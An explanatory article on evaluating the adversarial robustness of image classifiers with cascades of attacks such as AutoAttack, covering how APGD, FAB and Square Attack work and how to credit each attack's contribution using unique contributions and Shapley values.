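# Running adversarial attacks in sequence: what each added attack contributes and when an evaluation is complete

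## What is a cascade of attacks, and what does it measure?

A cascade of attacks tests how well a machine-learning model holds up when someone is trying to make it fail. The tester runs several attacks in a fixed order, each only on the inputs that the earlier attacks could not break. The result is the robust accuracy, which is the percentage of test inputs that the model still gets right after the last attack. The practice developed mostly around image classifiers. The best-known cascade is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, still uses AutoAttack to rank models.

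### Classifiers and threat models

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed number of classes. Most of the figures in this field come from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes (airplane, cat, truck and so on) and a test set of 10,000 small color photographs. For an image x and K classes, the network computes one score per class, the logits g₁(x), …, g_K(x), and its prediction f(x) is the class k with the highest logit.

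An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within stated limits, so that the model gets it wrong. Without limits, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck, and "truck" would then be the correct answer. The threat model defines which changes the attacker may make. For images, it usually specifies a distance measure and a maximum distance epsilon (ε), and the attacker may pick any valid image z whose distance from the original x is at most ε.

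The two most common distances are L-infinity and L2. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255, so every color value, stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, may change by up to 8 steps, and all of them may change at once. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its usual limit is 0.5 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The two limits allow quite different changes. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, far over the L2 limit. Changing one value by 0.5, half its range, meets the L2 limit but is about 16 times the L-infinity limit.

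Researchers choose these values so that the correct label should stay the same everywhere inside the limit (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*). Real attackers do not measure their changes in norms. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that this kind of threat model is highly limited, but defend it by arguing that a model that fails here will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

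### Robust accuracy, and why nobody computes it exactly

For test inputs x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ, the definition is

robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ f(z) = yᵢ for every allowed z with d(xᵢ, z) ≤ ε ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The original image is itself an allowed z, so an image that the model misreads with no attack at all counts as a failure. Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed ordinary ("clean") accuracy. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, put the same thing in terms of distance: each input has a smallest change that fools the model, and the input counts as robust if that change is larger than ε.

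Many papers use the term more loosely. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces the popular usage to Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who used it to mean accuracy under one particular attack with a fixed step size. That accuracy changes with the attack's settings, while the number in the definition depends only on the model, the test set and the threat model.

Robustness is hard to verify exactly because it must hold for every allowed z. Even with whole-number pixel values, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 leaves up to 17 choices for each of 3,072 values, so the number of candidate images can have about 3,780 digits. Some methods avoid checking every candidate, but *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced one of the first exact solvers, proves that verifying even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*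 (2018), that solver could take a few hours to check a single data point on a network of 300 hidden neurons. Exact verifiers have since improved, but *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) still describes them as relying on a search that takes exponential time in the worst case.

Proof methods that need less computation settle some inputs and leave others undecided. The share of inputs they prove safe is a certified lower bound on robust accuracy. For most networks this bound is well below the true robust accuracy, especially if the network was not trained for certification. It can be tight for networks that were. Croce and Hein found one such classifier of handwritten digits with a proved lower bound of 93.32%, and it still classified 93.96% of test images correctly under their attacks. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies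 between those two figures, which are 0.64 points apart.

For everything else, researchers use attacks. An attack searches for an allowed change to an input that fools the model, and either returns one or stops without finding one. A success is conclusive for that input, because anyone can measure the altered input's distance from the original and check that the model gets it wrong, but a failure leaves the matter open, since another attack, or the same one with more steps, might succeed. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, concluded that attacks can only give a lower bound on the true worst-case error rate. Equivalently, the share of inputs that survive every attack tried is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Each further attack can lower this bound or leave it unchanged.

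### The procedure

The cascade itself is short.

1. Give the model every test input unchanged. Drop the ones it gets wrong and count them as failures. The rest are the survivors.
2. Run the first attack on the survivors. Drop each input for which it finds a misclassified version within ε.
3. Run the second attack on the inputs that are left, and drop the ones it breaks.
4. Go on in the same way to the last attack.
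5. Divide the number of remaining survivors by the number of all test inputs, including those dropped at step 1.

Suppose a model classifies 850 of 1,000 test images correctly. The first attack breaks 300 of these, the second breaks 50 of the remaining 550, and the third breaks none. The robust accuracy is 500 out of 1,000, or 50%.

The tester would get the same number by running all three attacks separately on all 850 images and counting an image as broken when at least one attack broke it. Let S₀ be the set of inputs that the model gets right at the start, and B₁, …, B_m the sets of inputs that each attack breaks when run alone. The cascade removes B₁ from S₀, then whatever part of B₂ is left, and so on. What remains is S₀ without the union of all the B's, and a union does not depend on the order of its members. The final figure is therefore a worst case taken input by input. Reordering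 the attacks leaves it unchanged but can change how many inputs each attack is credited with breaking.

This argument assumes that each attack treats an input the same way regardless of which attacks ran before it, and that the model always gives the same output for the same input. The first condition holds only roughly, because attacks use random starting points. The effect is small for deterministic models. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds on four models and found standard deviations of at most 0.018 percentage points. Models with internal randomness can break the second condition, so this result doesn't extend to them.

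Before 2020, papers commonly listed accuracy under each attack and took the lowest figure as the model's robust accuracy. Taking the worst case per input can give a much lower figure, as Goodfellow showed with an example. If there are n inputs and n attacks, and each attack breaks a different single input, then each attack alone has an error rate of 1/n, which is close to zero when n is large. But an attacker who can choose an attack for each input breaks all n inputs.

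Carlini and colleagues recommended using the worst case for each input, but noted that the strongest single attack often comes very close to it. The gap is sometimes larger. When Croce and Hein ran their four attacks separately on one CIFAR-10 model, it still classified 69.62%, 29.73%, 29.10% and 66.77% of the images correctly. Only 26.93% of the images survived all four attacks, so 2.17% survived the strongest attack but were misclassified under at least one of the others.

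Counting this way assumes an attacker who can try every attack on each input and keep whichever one works. That assumption fits someone with a private copy of the model, but the count overstates the danger from someone who has little time or whose account the service will close after a few suspicious attempts, as Goodfellow also pointed out.

Running the attacks in sequence gives the same answer as running them separately but takes less computation, because once one attack finds an adversarial example for an input, later attacks can skip that input. On the model of Madry and colleagues, a standard reference on CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein's first attack cuts accuracy from 87.14% to 44.75%, so the second attack has 4,475 images to work on instead of 8,714. Their last attack may use up to 5,000 queries per image (a query is one forward or backward pass through the network). By then at least 4,286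 images have been removed, which saves up to about 21 million queries.

Weak models are therefore quicker to test. In the runs by Croce and colleagues, AutoAttack took 11.8 hours on a CIFAR-10 model with 62.82% robust accuracy and 6.6 hours on a CIFAR-100 model with 28.84%, though the models also differ in size and dataset. But later attacks skip images that have already been broken, so the evaluation doesn't show whether those attacks would have broken them too.

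### Why one attack was not enough

Attacks differ in how much access they have to the model. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, mainly its gradients, which give the direction to change each pixel value to make the model's answer worse. The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It takes a small step in that direction, moves the image back within ε if the step went too far, and repeats, often a hundred times or more. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, either the scores or just the predicted class. Evaluations normally give the attacker white-box access, following the principle from cryptography that a defense should not depend on keeping its design secret.

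A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so white-box attacks should do at least as well. When they do worse, the usual reason is gradient masking, where the model's gradients don't help an attacker find adversarial examples, even though they still exist. For example, a defense might round every pixel to one of a few levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to one pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow.

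Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, got around such defenses by running the rounding step as usual on the forward pass and computing the gradient as though the step were not there. They examined nine defenses from one leading conference, all with claims of white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

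An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs for a particular defense after studying how it works. Carlini and colleagues called the adaptive evaluation the most important section of any defense paper, because existing attacks with their default settings had only been used against older defenses. By 2020 most researchers proposing defenses were trying to evaluate them this way, but it did not help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen published defenses, almost all of which came with an adaptive evaluation, and got around every one. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

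There were also more ordinary reasons for distrust. Most papers relied on PGD alone or on a weaker attack, and PGD's result depends heavily on the chosen step size. Its usual loss function, the quantity the attack is meant to increase, can also fail on some models. Authors who wanted to report high robustness had little incentive to keep looking for settings that made the attack stronger.

### What AutoAttack was for

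Croce and Hein built a cascade of four attacks with no settings to choose. The first is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the standard cross-entropy loss. The second is the same method with a different loss, aimed at one chosen wrong class at a time. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class. These three are white-box. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. Croce and Hein picked attacks that were unlike one another, hoping that at least one would work where others failed.

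They then ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that always give the same output for the same input. In all but one case it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. In the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from a PGD variant with 180 restarts. These are large corrections for a test that nobody had tuned to any of the models. AutoAttack is still in routine use. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which studies a different question, uses the same four attacks on 1,024 images to measure how vulnerable its models are.

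Croce and Hein wrote that AutoAttack was not the "ultimate adversarial attack" and proposed it as the minimal test for any new defense, though many later users have claimed more for it. Their position is consistent with the finding of Tramèr and colleagues that a strong evaluation has to fit the defense. A fixed cascade treats every model the same way and keeps people who want a good score from choosing the settings. But it doesn't measure how far the robust accuracy it reports is above the true value. Scionis and colleagues observe that a high robust accuracy from AutoAttack, on its own, may mean either a strong defense or a weak attack.

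## What does each attack in the standard cascade do?

AutoAttack runs APGD-CE, APGD-T, FAB-T and Square Attack, in that order. Croce and Hein designed the first two to correct the two weaknesses of projected gradient descent (PGD), its fixed step size and its loss function.

### Projected gradient descent and its step size

PGD searches the allowed images for the one with the highest loss L. Under an L-infinity limit, its step from the current image x_k to the next one is

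x_{k+1} = P( x_k + η · sign(∇L(x_k)) )

Here η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction, up or down, for each value. The projection P moves the image back within ε and keeps every pixel value in the valid range. Under an L2 limit, the attack uses the gradient scaled to length 1 instead of its sign. The search often starts from a random point inside the limit.

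In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart, but with very similar losses and no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would find much better solutions, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. Their runs all maximized the cross-entropy loss on networks they had trained themselves, and the conjecture did not hold for every later defense.

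No single PGD step size suits every model. Croce and Hein ran PGD with 100 iterations and five restarts at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. On a network by Mustafa and colleagues, the smallest steps left 17.04% robust accuracy and the largest left 4.39%. On a network by Chan and colleagues, the smallest steps left 1.89% and the largest left 9.67%. A tester who uses one step size for both models will badly overstate the robustness of one of them. Extra iterations don't solve this, because the loss tends to plateau after a few steps. Very small steps delay the plateau but don't improve the result.

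### APGD-CE: a step size that adjusts itself

APGD (Auto-PGD) starts with large steps to explore the allowed region and shortens them when progress stalls. The first step size is 2ε, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. The tester chooses only the number of iterations, which AutoAttack sets to 100.

Each iteration computes an ordinary PGD step, to a point z, and then adds momentum:

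x_{k+1} = P( x_k + 0.75 · (z − x_k) + 0.25 · (x_k − x_{k−1}) )

The image moves three quarters of the way along the new step and also repeats a quarter of its previous movement. Croce and Hein added this second term to keep some of the previous direction, because the early steps are large. The algorithm also stores the image with the highest loss so far.

At certain checkpoints the algorithm decides whether to halve the step size. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6, so a run of 100 iterations has checkpoints at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The step size is halved if either of two conditions holds:

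1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The first condition detects steps that are too long and keep overshooting. The second detects cycles. For example, an attack could increase the objective on three steps out of four and lose all the gains on the fourth, which would satisfy the 75% rule indefinitely without making progress. After each halving, the search restarts from the stored best image, since shorter steps are only useful near a good candidate.

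Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models trained to resist L-infinity changes. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Averaged over all 43 models, it left 54.00% robust accuracy, against 54.84% for the PGD version that was most often the strongest. This average gain is small, and APGD's main value is that nobody has to guess the step size. PGD won mostly on models where the extreme step size of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these defenses distort the loss so much that PGD with such large steps works as a kind of informed random search.

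### Why cross-entropy gradients vanish

Adjusting the step size can't help if the gradient is zero, and with the cross-entropy loss it often is. The network converts its logits g₁, …, g_K into probabilities p_i = e^{g_i} / Σ_j e^{g_j}. For an image with correct class y, the cross-entropy loss is

CE = −log p_y = −g_y + log Σ_j e^{g_j}

and its gradient with respect to the image is

∇CE = (p_y − 1) · ∇g_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i · ∇g_i

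The probabilities sum to 1, so 1 − p_y equals the sum of the other p_i, and the gradient simplifies to

∇CE = Σ_{i≠y} p_i · ∇(g_i − g_y)

Each wrong class i contributes the direction that raises its logit relative to the correct class's logit, with weight p_i. That weight is at most e^{−(g_y − g_i)}, so it shrinks exponentially as the correct class's lead grows. With a lead of 10, it is below 0.00005.

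The L-infinity attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does no harm unless numerical errors make it zero or change its sign. Networks usually run in single precision, which can't represent numbers much smaller than 2^−127, or about e^−88. Once the lead is around 100, every weight becomes exactly zero, and so does the gradient, so PGD stays where it is. A milder error starts at a lead of about 17, where p_y rounds to exactly 1. The term with ∇g_y then drops out while the others remain, and the computed direction is wrong. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, trace the failures of cross-entropy attacks to underflow and rounding, and relate the size of these errors to the gap between the two highest logits.

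The scale of the logits doesn't affect real robustness. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 doesn't change its predictions or its adversarial examples, but it turns a lead of 5 into a lead of 500, and the gradient disappears.

Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and each time ran 100 iterations of PGD on 1,000 test images with the cross-entropy loss and ε = 0.031. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, and PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness. Changing the step size had no effect on the original network, where all six versions of PGD, and APGD, left accuracy at 78.94%. The network's clean accuracy was 81.30%, and the full cascade reduced it to 40.22%.

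*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019), which introduced FAB, the third attack in the cascade, gives a more extreme example. On a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues, PGD with cross-entropy left 90.2% robust accuracy at both step sizes tried, ε/10 and ε/2. After the logits were divided by a million, it left 12.9% with steps of ε/10 and 2.5% with steps of ε/2. The loss and the step size both inflated the original robust accuracy, but the loss accounted for most of the difference.

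One remedy is to keep the cross-entropy loss and rescale the logits during the attack. At every iteration, Yu and colleagues divide the logits by the current gap between the top two, then multiply by a constant t. The part of the gradient toward the runner-up class then has weight (t / gap) · (1 − p_y). A small t makes the first factor small and a large t makes the second small, so the best value lies in between, at about 1.28 when there are only two classes. Their loss produced stronger attacks than plain cross-entropy on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

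AutoAttack's first attack does not correct for the scaling problem. Croce and Hein kept plain cross-entropy partly because it works best on models with internal randomness, and they relied on the second attack to handle scaling.

### APGD-T: a loss that ignores scale, and nine targets

An older alternative to cross-entropy is the CW loss, named after Carlini and Wagner. It is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one:

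CW = max_{i≠y} g_i − g_y

It is positive exactly when the model gets the image wrong, and it contains no exponentials. But it still grows with the logits, so an extreme scaling could in principle hide its gradient too. Croce and Hein removed the scale by dividing by another difference of logits. Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃ ≥ … be the logits in descending order. The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, loss is

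DLR = −( g_y − max_{i≠y} g_i ) / ( s₁ − s₃ )

Shifting or rescaling the logits does not change the DLR loss. If every logit g becomes a·g + b, with a > 0, the order of the logits stays the same, b cancels inside each difference, and a cancels between the numerator and the denominator. For example, if the correct class has logit 9 and the next two have 6 and 3, the DLR loss is −3/6 = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 and adding 7 gives 907, 607 and 307, and the DLR loss is still −300/600 = −0.5, while the CW loss goes from −3 to −300.

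For a correctly classified image, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive when a wrong class has the highest logit. The denominator also affects the direction of the search. With logits of 9, 6 and 0, the correct class leads by the same 3 points, but the loss is −1/3, higher than −0.5. So the attack favors images where one wrong class's logit is close to the correct class's and the third is much lower, as happens just before the prediction changes.

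With APGD as the search method, average robust accuracy over the 43 models was 54.00% for cross-entropy, 49.46% for CW and 48.53% for DLR. Across the search methods that Croce and Hein tried, CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better. CW was stronger on the network by Atzmon and colleagues, where APGD left about 40% robust accuracy with CW and 44.50% with DLR.

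All of these losses are untargeted, meaning that any wrong class will do. In practice, an untargeted attack mostly follows whichever wrong class is ahead at the moment, and if the way to that class is blocked it may never try the others. APGD-T runs APGD once for each of several target classes t, with the loss

Targeted DLR = −( g_y − g_t ) / ( s₁ − (s₃ + s₄)/2 )

The new denominator uses the average of the third and fourth logits because the old one, s₁ − s₃, would equal the numerator if the target were the third-ranked class. The loss would then be −1 for every nearby image, with no gradient to follow. The new loss still has both invariances, since a shift b cancels (b − (b + b)/2 = 0) and so does a factor a.

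AutoAttack runs its targeted DLR attack for 100 iterations on each of nine targets, the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. Croce and Hein compared it with the untargeted DLR attack with five restarts. Outside MNIST, the targeted version was stronger on 35 of 36 models. The largest improvement was on a network by Kim and Wang, where robust accuracy was 35.93% instead of 48.41%. On most of the MNIST models, the untargeted version was stronger, by at most 1.41 points.

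On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong class, but the choice of targets matters on CIFAR-100, which has 99 wrong classes, and on the ImageNet photograph dataset, which has 999. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, show ImageNet images on which AutoAttack fails but the same targeted attack succeeds when it aims at the class ranked 18th or 52nd by logit. The wrong class with the highest logit isn't always the one with the nearest boundary. For a linear classifier under an L2 limit, the distance to the boundary with class j is the correct class's lead over j divided by the rate at which that lead can shrink. If the correct class leads one rival by 2 and can lose 1 point of that lead per unit of distance, the boundary is 2 units away. If it leads another rival by 6 but can lose 6 points per unit, that boundary is only 1 unit away. Melamed and colleagues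 rank 100 candidate classes by this ratio and attack the nine with the smallest ratios.

### FAB-T: the smallest change that crosses the boundary

FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) also uses this ratio. It looks for the smallest change to the input that causes a misclassification, and the tester then compares the size of that change with ε. One run therefore gives the robust accuracy at every ε, though the cascade uses only one value of ε.

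For an original image x₀ with correct class y and a target class t, the targeted version, FAB-T, works as follows.

1. At the current image x_k, approximate the boundary between y and t by a flat plane. The difference g_t − g_y and its gradient are enough to define the plane.
2. Find the valid image on that plane that is nearest to x_k, and the one that is nearest to x₀.
3. Take a weighted average of the two, with a weight of at most 0.1 on the second, and overshoot slightly so that the new image lands on the far side of the boundary.
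4. If the model gets the new image wrong, store it if it is the closest one so far. Then move it 10% of the way back toward x₀ and continue from there.
5. After the last iteration, use three more forward passes to search the line between the stored image and x₀ for a closer point that the model still gets wrong.

Steps 3 and 4 together make the search follow the boundary while moving closer to the original. The model's final prediction doesn't have to be t, since any misclassification counts.

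FAB has no step size, because the distance to the plane determines how far it moves. Scaling or shifting the logits doesn't affect it either. Multiplying all the logits by a constant multiplies g_t − g_y and its gradient by the same constant, so the plane stays where it was, and adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change g_t − g_y. On the network by Pang and colleagues where PGD left 90.2% robust accuracy, Croce and Hein ran FAB on the original logits and it left 0.3%.

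The untargeted version of FAB needs the gradient of every logit at every iteration, which takes too much computation with 1,000 classes. FAB-T needs only the gradient of the difference between two logits. AutoAttack runs it on the same nine target classes as APGD-T.

APGD-T, which runs earlier in the cascade, has already dealt with the step size and scaling problems, so FAB-T mostly adds a different search path. When each attack runs alone on the standard CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, FAB-T is slightly weaker, leaving 44.75% robust accuracy against 44.28% for APGD-T. On one of two networks by Wang and Zhang, FAB-T is stronger, leaving 31.19% against 33.61%, so it must have broken at least 242 test images, out of 10,000, that APGD-T did not. Some researchers now leave it out. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB from its AutoAttack runs as "significantly less effective"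 on the models it tests.

FAB-T still depends on gradients, and a defense can make these useless for reasons unrelated to scale. A network by Xiao and colleagues keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so its output jumps as the pixel values change. This makes a flat approximation of the boundary almost useless to the attacker. The network's accuracy under FAB-T was 79.28%, the same as its clean accuracy, so the attack didn't break a single image.

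### Square Attack: random search without gradients

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced the cascade's one black-box attack. It uses random search, one of the simplest optimization methods, to try to lower the margin (the score of the correct class minus the highest wrong score) until it falls below zero.

Under an L-infinity limit, it starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image. Each stripe is +ε or −ε in each color channel, chosen at random. It then repeats the following steps:

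1. Pick a square at a random position.
2. In each color channel, set the change across the whole square to +ε or −ε at random.
3. Run the model once. If the margin has fallen, keep the new square, and otherwise go back to the previous image.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. In AutoAttack, each square first covers about 80% of the image, and that share halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries. On a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, the square's side shrinks from 29 pixels to 4. The attack stops at the first success or after 5,000 queries.

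Successful L-infinity attacks usually change almost every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, so Square Attack doesn't use queries on smaller changes. It changes square regions because most image networks begin by applying filters to small square regions. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square completely covers the largest number of these regions. In their tests on a standard ImageNet network, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares, compared with 339 when the same number of pixels were scattered at random. Starting from stripes instead of random noise cut the median from 26 queries to 11.

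The L2 version must keep the total change within a limit, so it can't push every pixel to the maximum. It picks two windows at random and removes the change from one so that it can increase the change in the other.

Square Attack can get past defenses that rely on misleading gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on an MNIST model trained to resist L-infinity changes, which also looks robust to L2 changes because its gradients mislead PGD. At an L2 limit of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts left 36.0% robust accuracy, while a single run of Square Attack left 2.4%. Avoiding gradients wasn't enough by itself, because SignHunter, another black-box attack, left 94.9%. SignHunter searches only the corners of a box that fits inside the L2 limit, so it misses most of the allowed images.

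On Xiao and colleagues' network, where FAB-T failed completely, Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 20.44%, compared with 32.34% for APGD-T. It was the strongest single attack on all nine MNIST models in the AutoAttack paper. Because it relies on random search, Square Attack is usually much weaker than gradient-based attacks when gradients are informative. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, it left robust accuracy at 53.10%, nearly 9 points higher than APGD-T did.

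### Costs and worst cases

The table gives Melamed and colleagues' count of the most queries each attack can make on one survivor. The last column shows how badly each attack can fail. It gives the largest difference Croce and Hein found, across the 49 deterministic models in their evaluation, between robust accuracy under that attack alone and under the strongest single attack on the same model.

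| Attack | What it uses | What it optimizes | Queries per survivor | Largest gap to the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Gradients of the loss | Raises cross-entropy, toward any wrong class | 200 | 89 points |
| APGD-T | Gradients of the loss | Raises targeted DLR, for nine classes in turn | 1,800 | Under 12 points |
| FAB-T | Gradients of logit differences | Shrinks the change that crosses the boundary, for nine classes in turn | 2,727 | 59 points |
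| Square Attack | Scores only | Lowers the margin by random search | 5,000 | 70 points |

The total is 9,727 queries, and the last two attacks account for 79% of it. Measurements agree with these counts. Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) ran the cascade on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a recent robust model in *Less is More?*. FAB-T added an average of 1,850 queries per test image, or about 2,730 for each of the 67.8% of images that had survived the earlier attacks. The same calculation for Square Attack gives about 5,000.

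APGD-CE has its largest gap on the network by Pang and colleagues with the oversized logits, where it left 89.48% accuracy and both APGD-T and FAB-T left 0.00%. APGD-T and FAB-T both have their largest gaps on the network by Xiao and colleagues, where Square Attack did best. Square Attack's gap of 70 points comes from the network by Chan and colleagues, where it left 71.43% and APGD-T left 0.53%. It has an even larger gap, more than 88 points, on a network in an appendix to the same paper, tested at ε = 0.02, where it left 88.55% and APGD-T left 0.01%.

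These gaps compare each attack only with the other three, so they understate an attack's weakness when all four miss adversarial examples. Croce and Hein reran Square Attack on Xiao and colleagues' network with 10,000 queries and ten restarts. The network still classified 8.0% of 500 images correctly, compared with 20.44% of the full test set at the standard setting. Against the longer run, APGD-T's worst gap is about 24 points, twice the figure in the table.

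## How is each attack's contribution measured, and why does the order matter?

Two attacks can leave a model with the same robust accuracy and still break different inputs. Croce and Hein gave this as one reason for combining attacks that work in different ways. A tester measuring an attack's contribution therefore needs to know which inputs it breaks as well as how many.

### Attacks as sets of inputs

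An attack's break set is the set of inputs it breaks when run alone. A cascade breaks the union of its attacks' break sets. The size of this union, as a function of which attacks are included, is a coverage function, and much of what follows is standard theory about such functions.

Suppose a model correctly classifies all 100 inputs in a test set, so each input is one percentage point of accuracy. Attack A breaks 40 of them, B breaks 42 and C breaks 15. A and B share 38 of these broken inputs, A and C share 10, B and C share 11, and all three share 9. Together the attacks break 40 + 42 + 15 − 38 − 10 − 11 + 9 = 47 inputs, so the robust accuracy is 53%. The inputs fall into eight groups according to which attacks break them.

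| Which attacks break the input | Inputs |
|---|---|
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 2 |
| C only | 3 |
| A and B, not C | 29 |
| A and C, not B | 1 |
| B and C, not A | 2 |
| A, B and C | 9 |
| None | 53 |

A and B are nearly the same attack, while C is much weaker but finds some inputs that they miss.

### Four measures of contribution

The simplest measure of an attack's contribution is the number of inputs it breaks when run alone, which is 40 for A, 42 for B and 15 for C. This is the right measure for someone who has time to run only one attack. The three counts add up to 97, about twice the 47 inputs the attacks break together, because an input is counted once for each attack that breaks it.

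An attack's marginal drop is the fall in robust accuracy when it joins the attacks already run. Running attacks A, B and C in that order gives drops of 40, 4 and 3 points, while the order C, B, A gives 15, 31 and 1. Both figures for B are correct, because B lowers accuracy by 4 points after A has run and by 31 after C has run. A list of drops therefore means little unless the tester also states the order.

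An attack's unique contribution is its marginal drop when it runs last, which is the number of inputs that only that attack breaks. It is 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, so C has the largest unique contribution even though it is the weakest attack on its own. If a tester leaves out one attack, the reported robust accuracy rises by exactly that attack's unique contribution. Adding unique contributions doesn't give the effect of leaving out two attacks. Leaving out A raises robust accuracy by 1 point and leaving out B raises it by 2, but leaving out both raises it by 32, because A and B both break 29 inputs that C doesn't.

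Near-copies make this problem worse. If the tester adds an exact copy of B to the set, B's unique contribution falls from 2 to 0, and the copy's is also 0. In *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues found the same problem with SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true. A portfolio of solvers solves every problem that at least one member solves, so the arithmetic is the same as for attacks. In one track of the 2014 SAT competition, the solvers Riss and Riss.1 each solved 172 of 300 problems, and both had a unique contribution of zero. Most of the 33 solvers in that track had a unique contribution of zero or close to it.

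Fréchette and colleagues instead recommend the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. An attack's Shapley value is the average of its marginal drops over all possible orders. Three attacks can run in six orders, and A's drops in those orders are 40, 40, 2, 1, 30 and 1, which average 19. The averages for B and C are 20.5 and 7.5.

The Shapley value is simple to compute for attacks because it splits each broken input equally among the attacks that break it. If k attacks can break an input, it counts toward the drop of whichever of them runs first. In a random order, each of the k is equally likely to run first, so each gets 1/k of the input on average. A gets 1 input of its own, half of the 29 it shares with B, half of the 1 it shares with C, and a third of the 9 that all three break, which gives 1 + 14.5 + 0.5 + 3 = 19.

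The equal split also follows from four conditions that a fair division might meet. The shares add up to the total. An attack that never adds anything gets nothing. Two attacks that always add the same amount get equal shares. If the total is a sum of parts, each attack's share is the sum of its shares in the parts. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four conditions. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026), which is about paying publishers whose text goes into AI answers, uses these conditions to derive the split. For attacks, each broken input is a separate game worth 1. Attacks that don't break the input get nothing, those that do split the 1 equally because they are interchangeable, and each attack's shares add up across inputs.

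| Measure | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs broken when run alone | 40 | 42 | 15 | 97 |
| Marginal drop in the order A, B, C | 40 | 4 | 3 | 47 |
| Marginal drop in the order C, B, A | 1 | 31 | 15 | 47 |
| Unique contribution | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 19 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 47 |

*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025), which divides credit among the sources behind an AI-written answer, gives two objections to unique contributions, and the table shows both. The scores don't add up to the total (here 6 instead of 47), and they give too little credit to sources that overlap.

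The choice of measure can greatly change a ranking. In the application track of the 2013 SAT competition, the solver minipure ranked third from last when judged alone but second by Shapley value, because it solved problems that few other solvers could. In the 2014 track with the two Riss solvers, SparrowToRiss ranked first by Shapley value even though it was never the only solver to solve a problem.

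The Shapley value shares credit among attacks, and it can mislead someone choosing which ones to run. In the example, A and B have the highest Shapley values, but together they break 44 inputs, the fewest of any pair. A and C break 45, and B and C break 46. *Redundancy-aware unsupervised ranking based on game theory* (2022), which ranks sets of genes, similarly warns that Shapley values favor large sets and aren't designed to give low overlap or high coverage.

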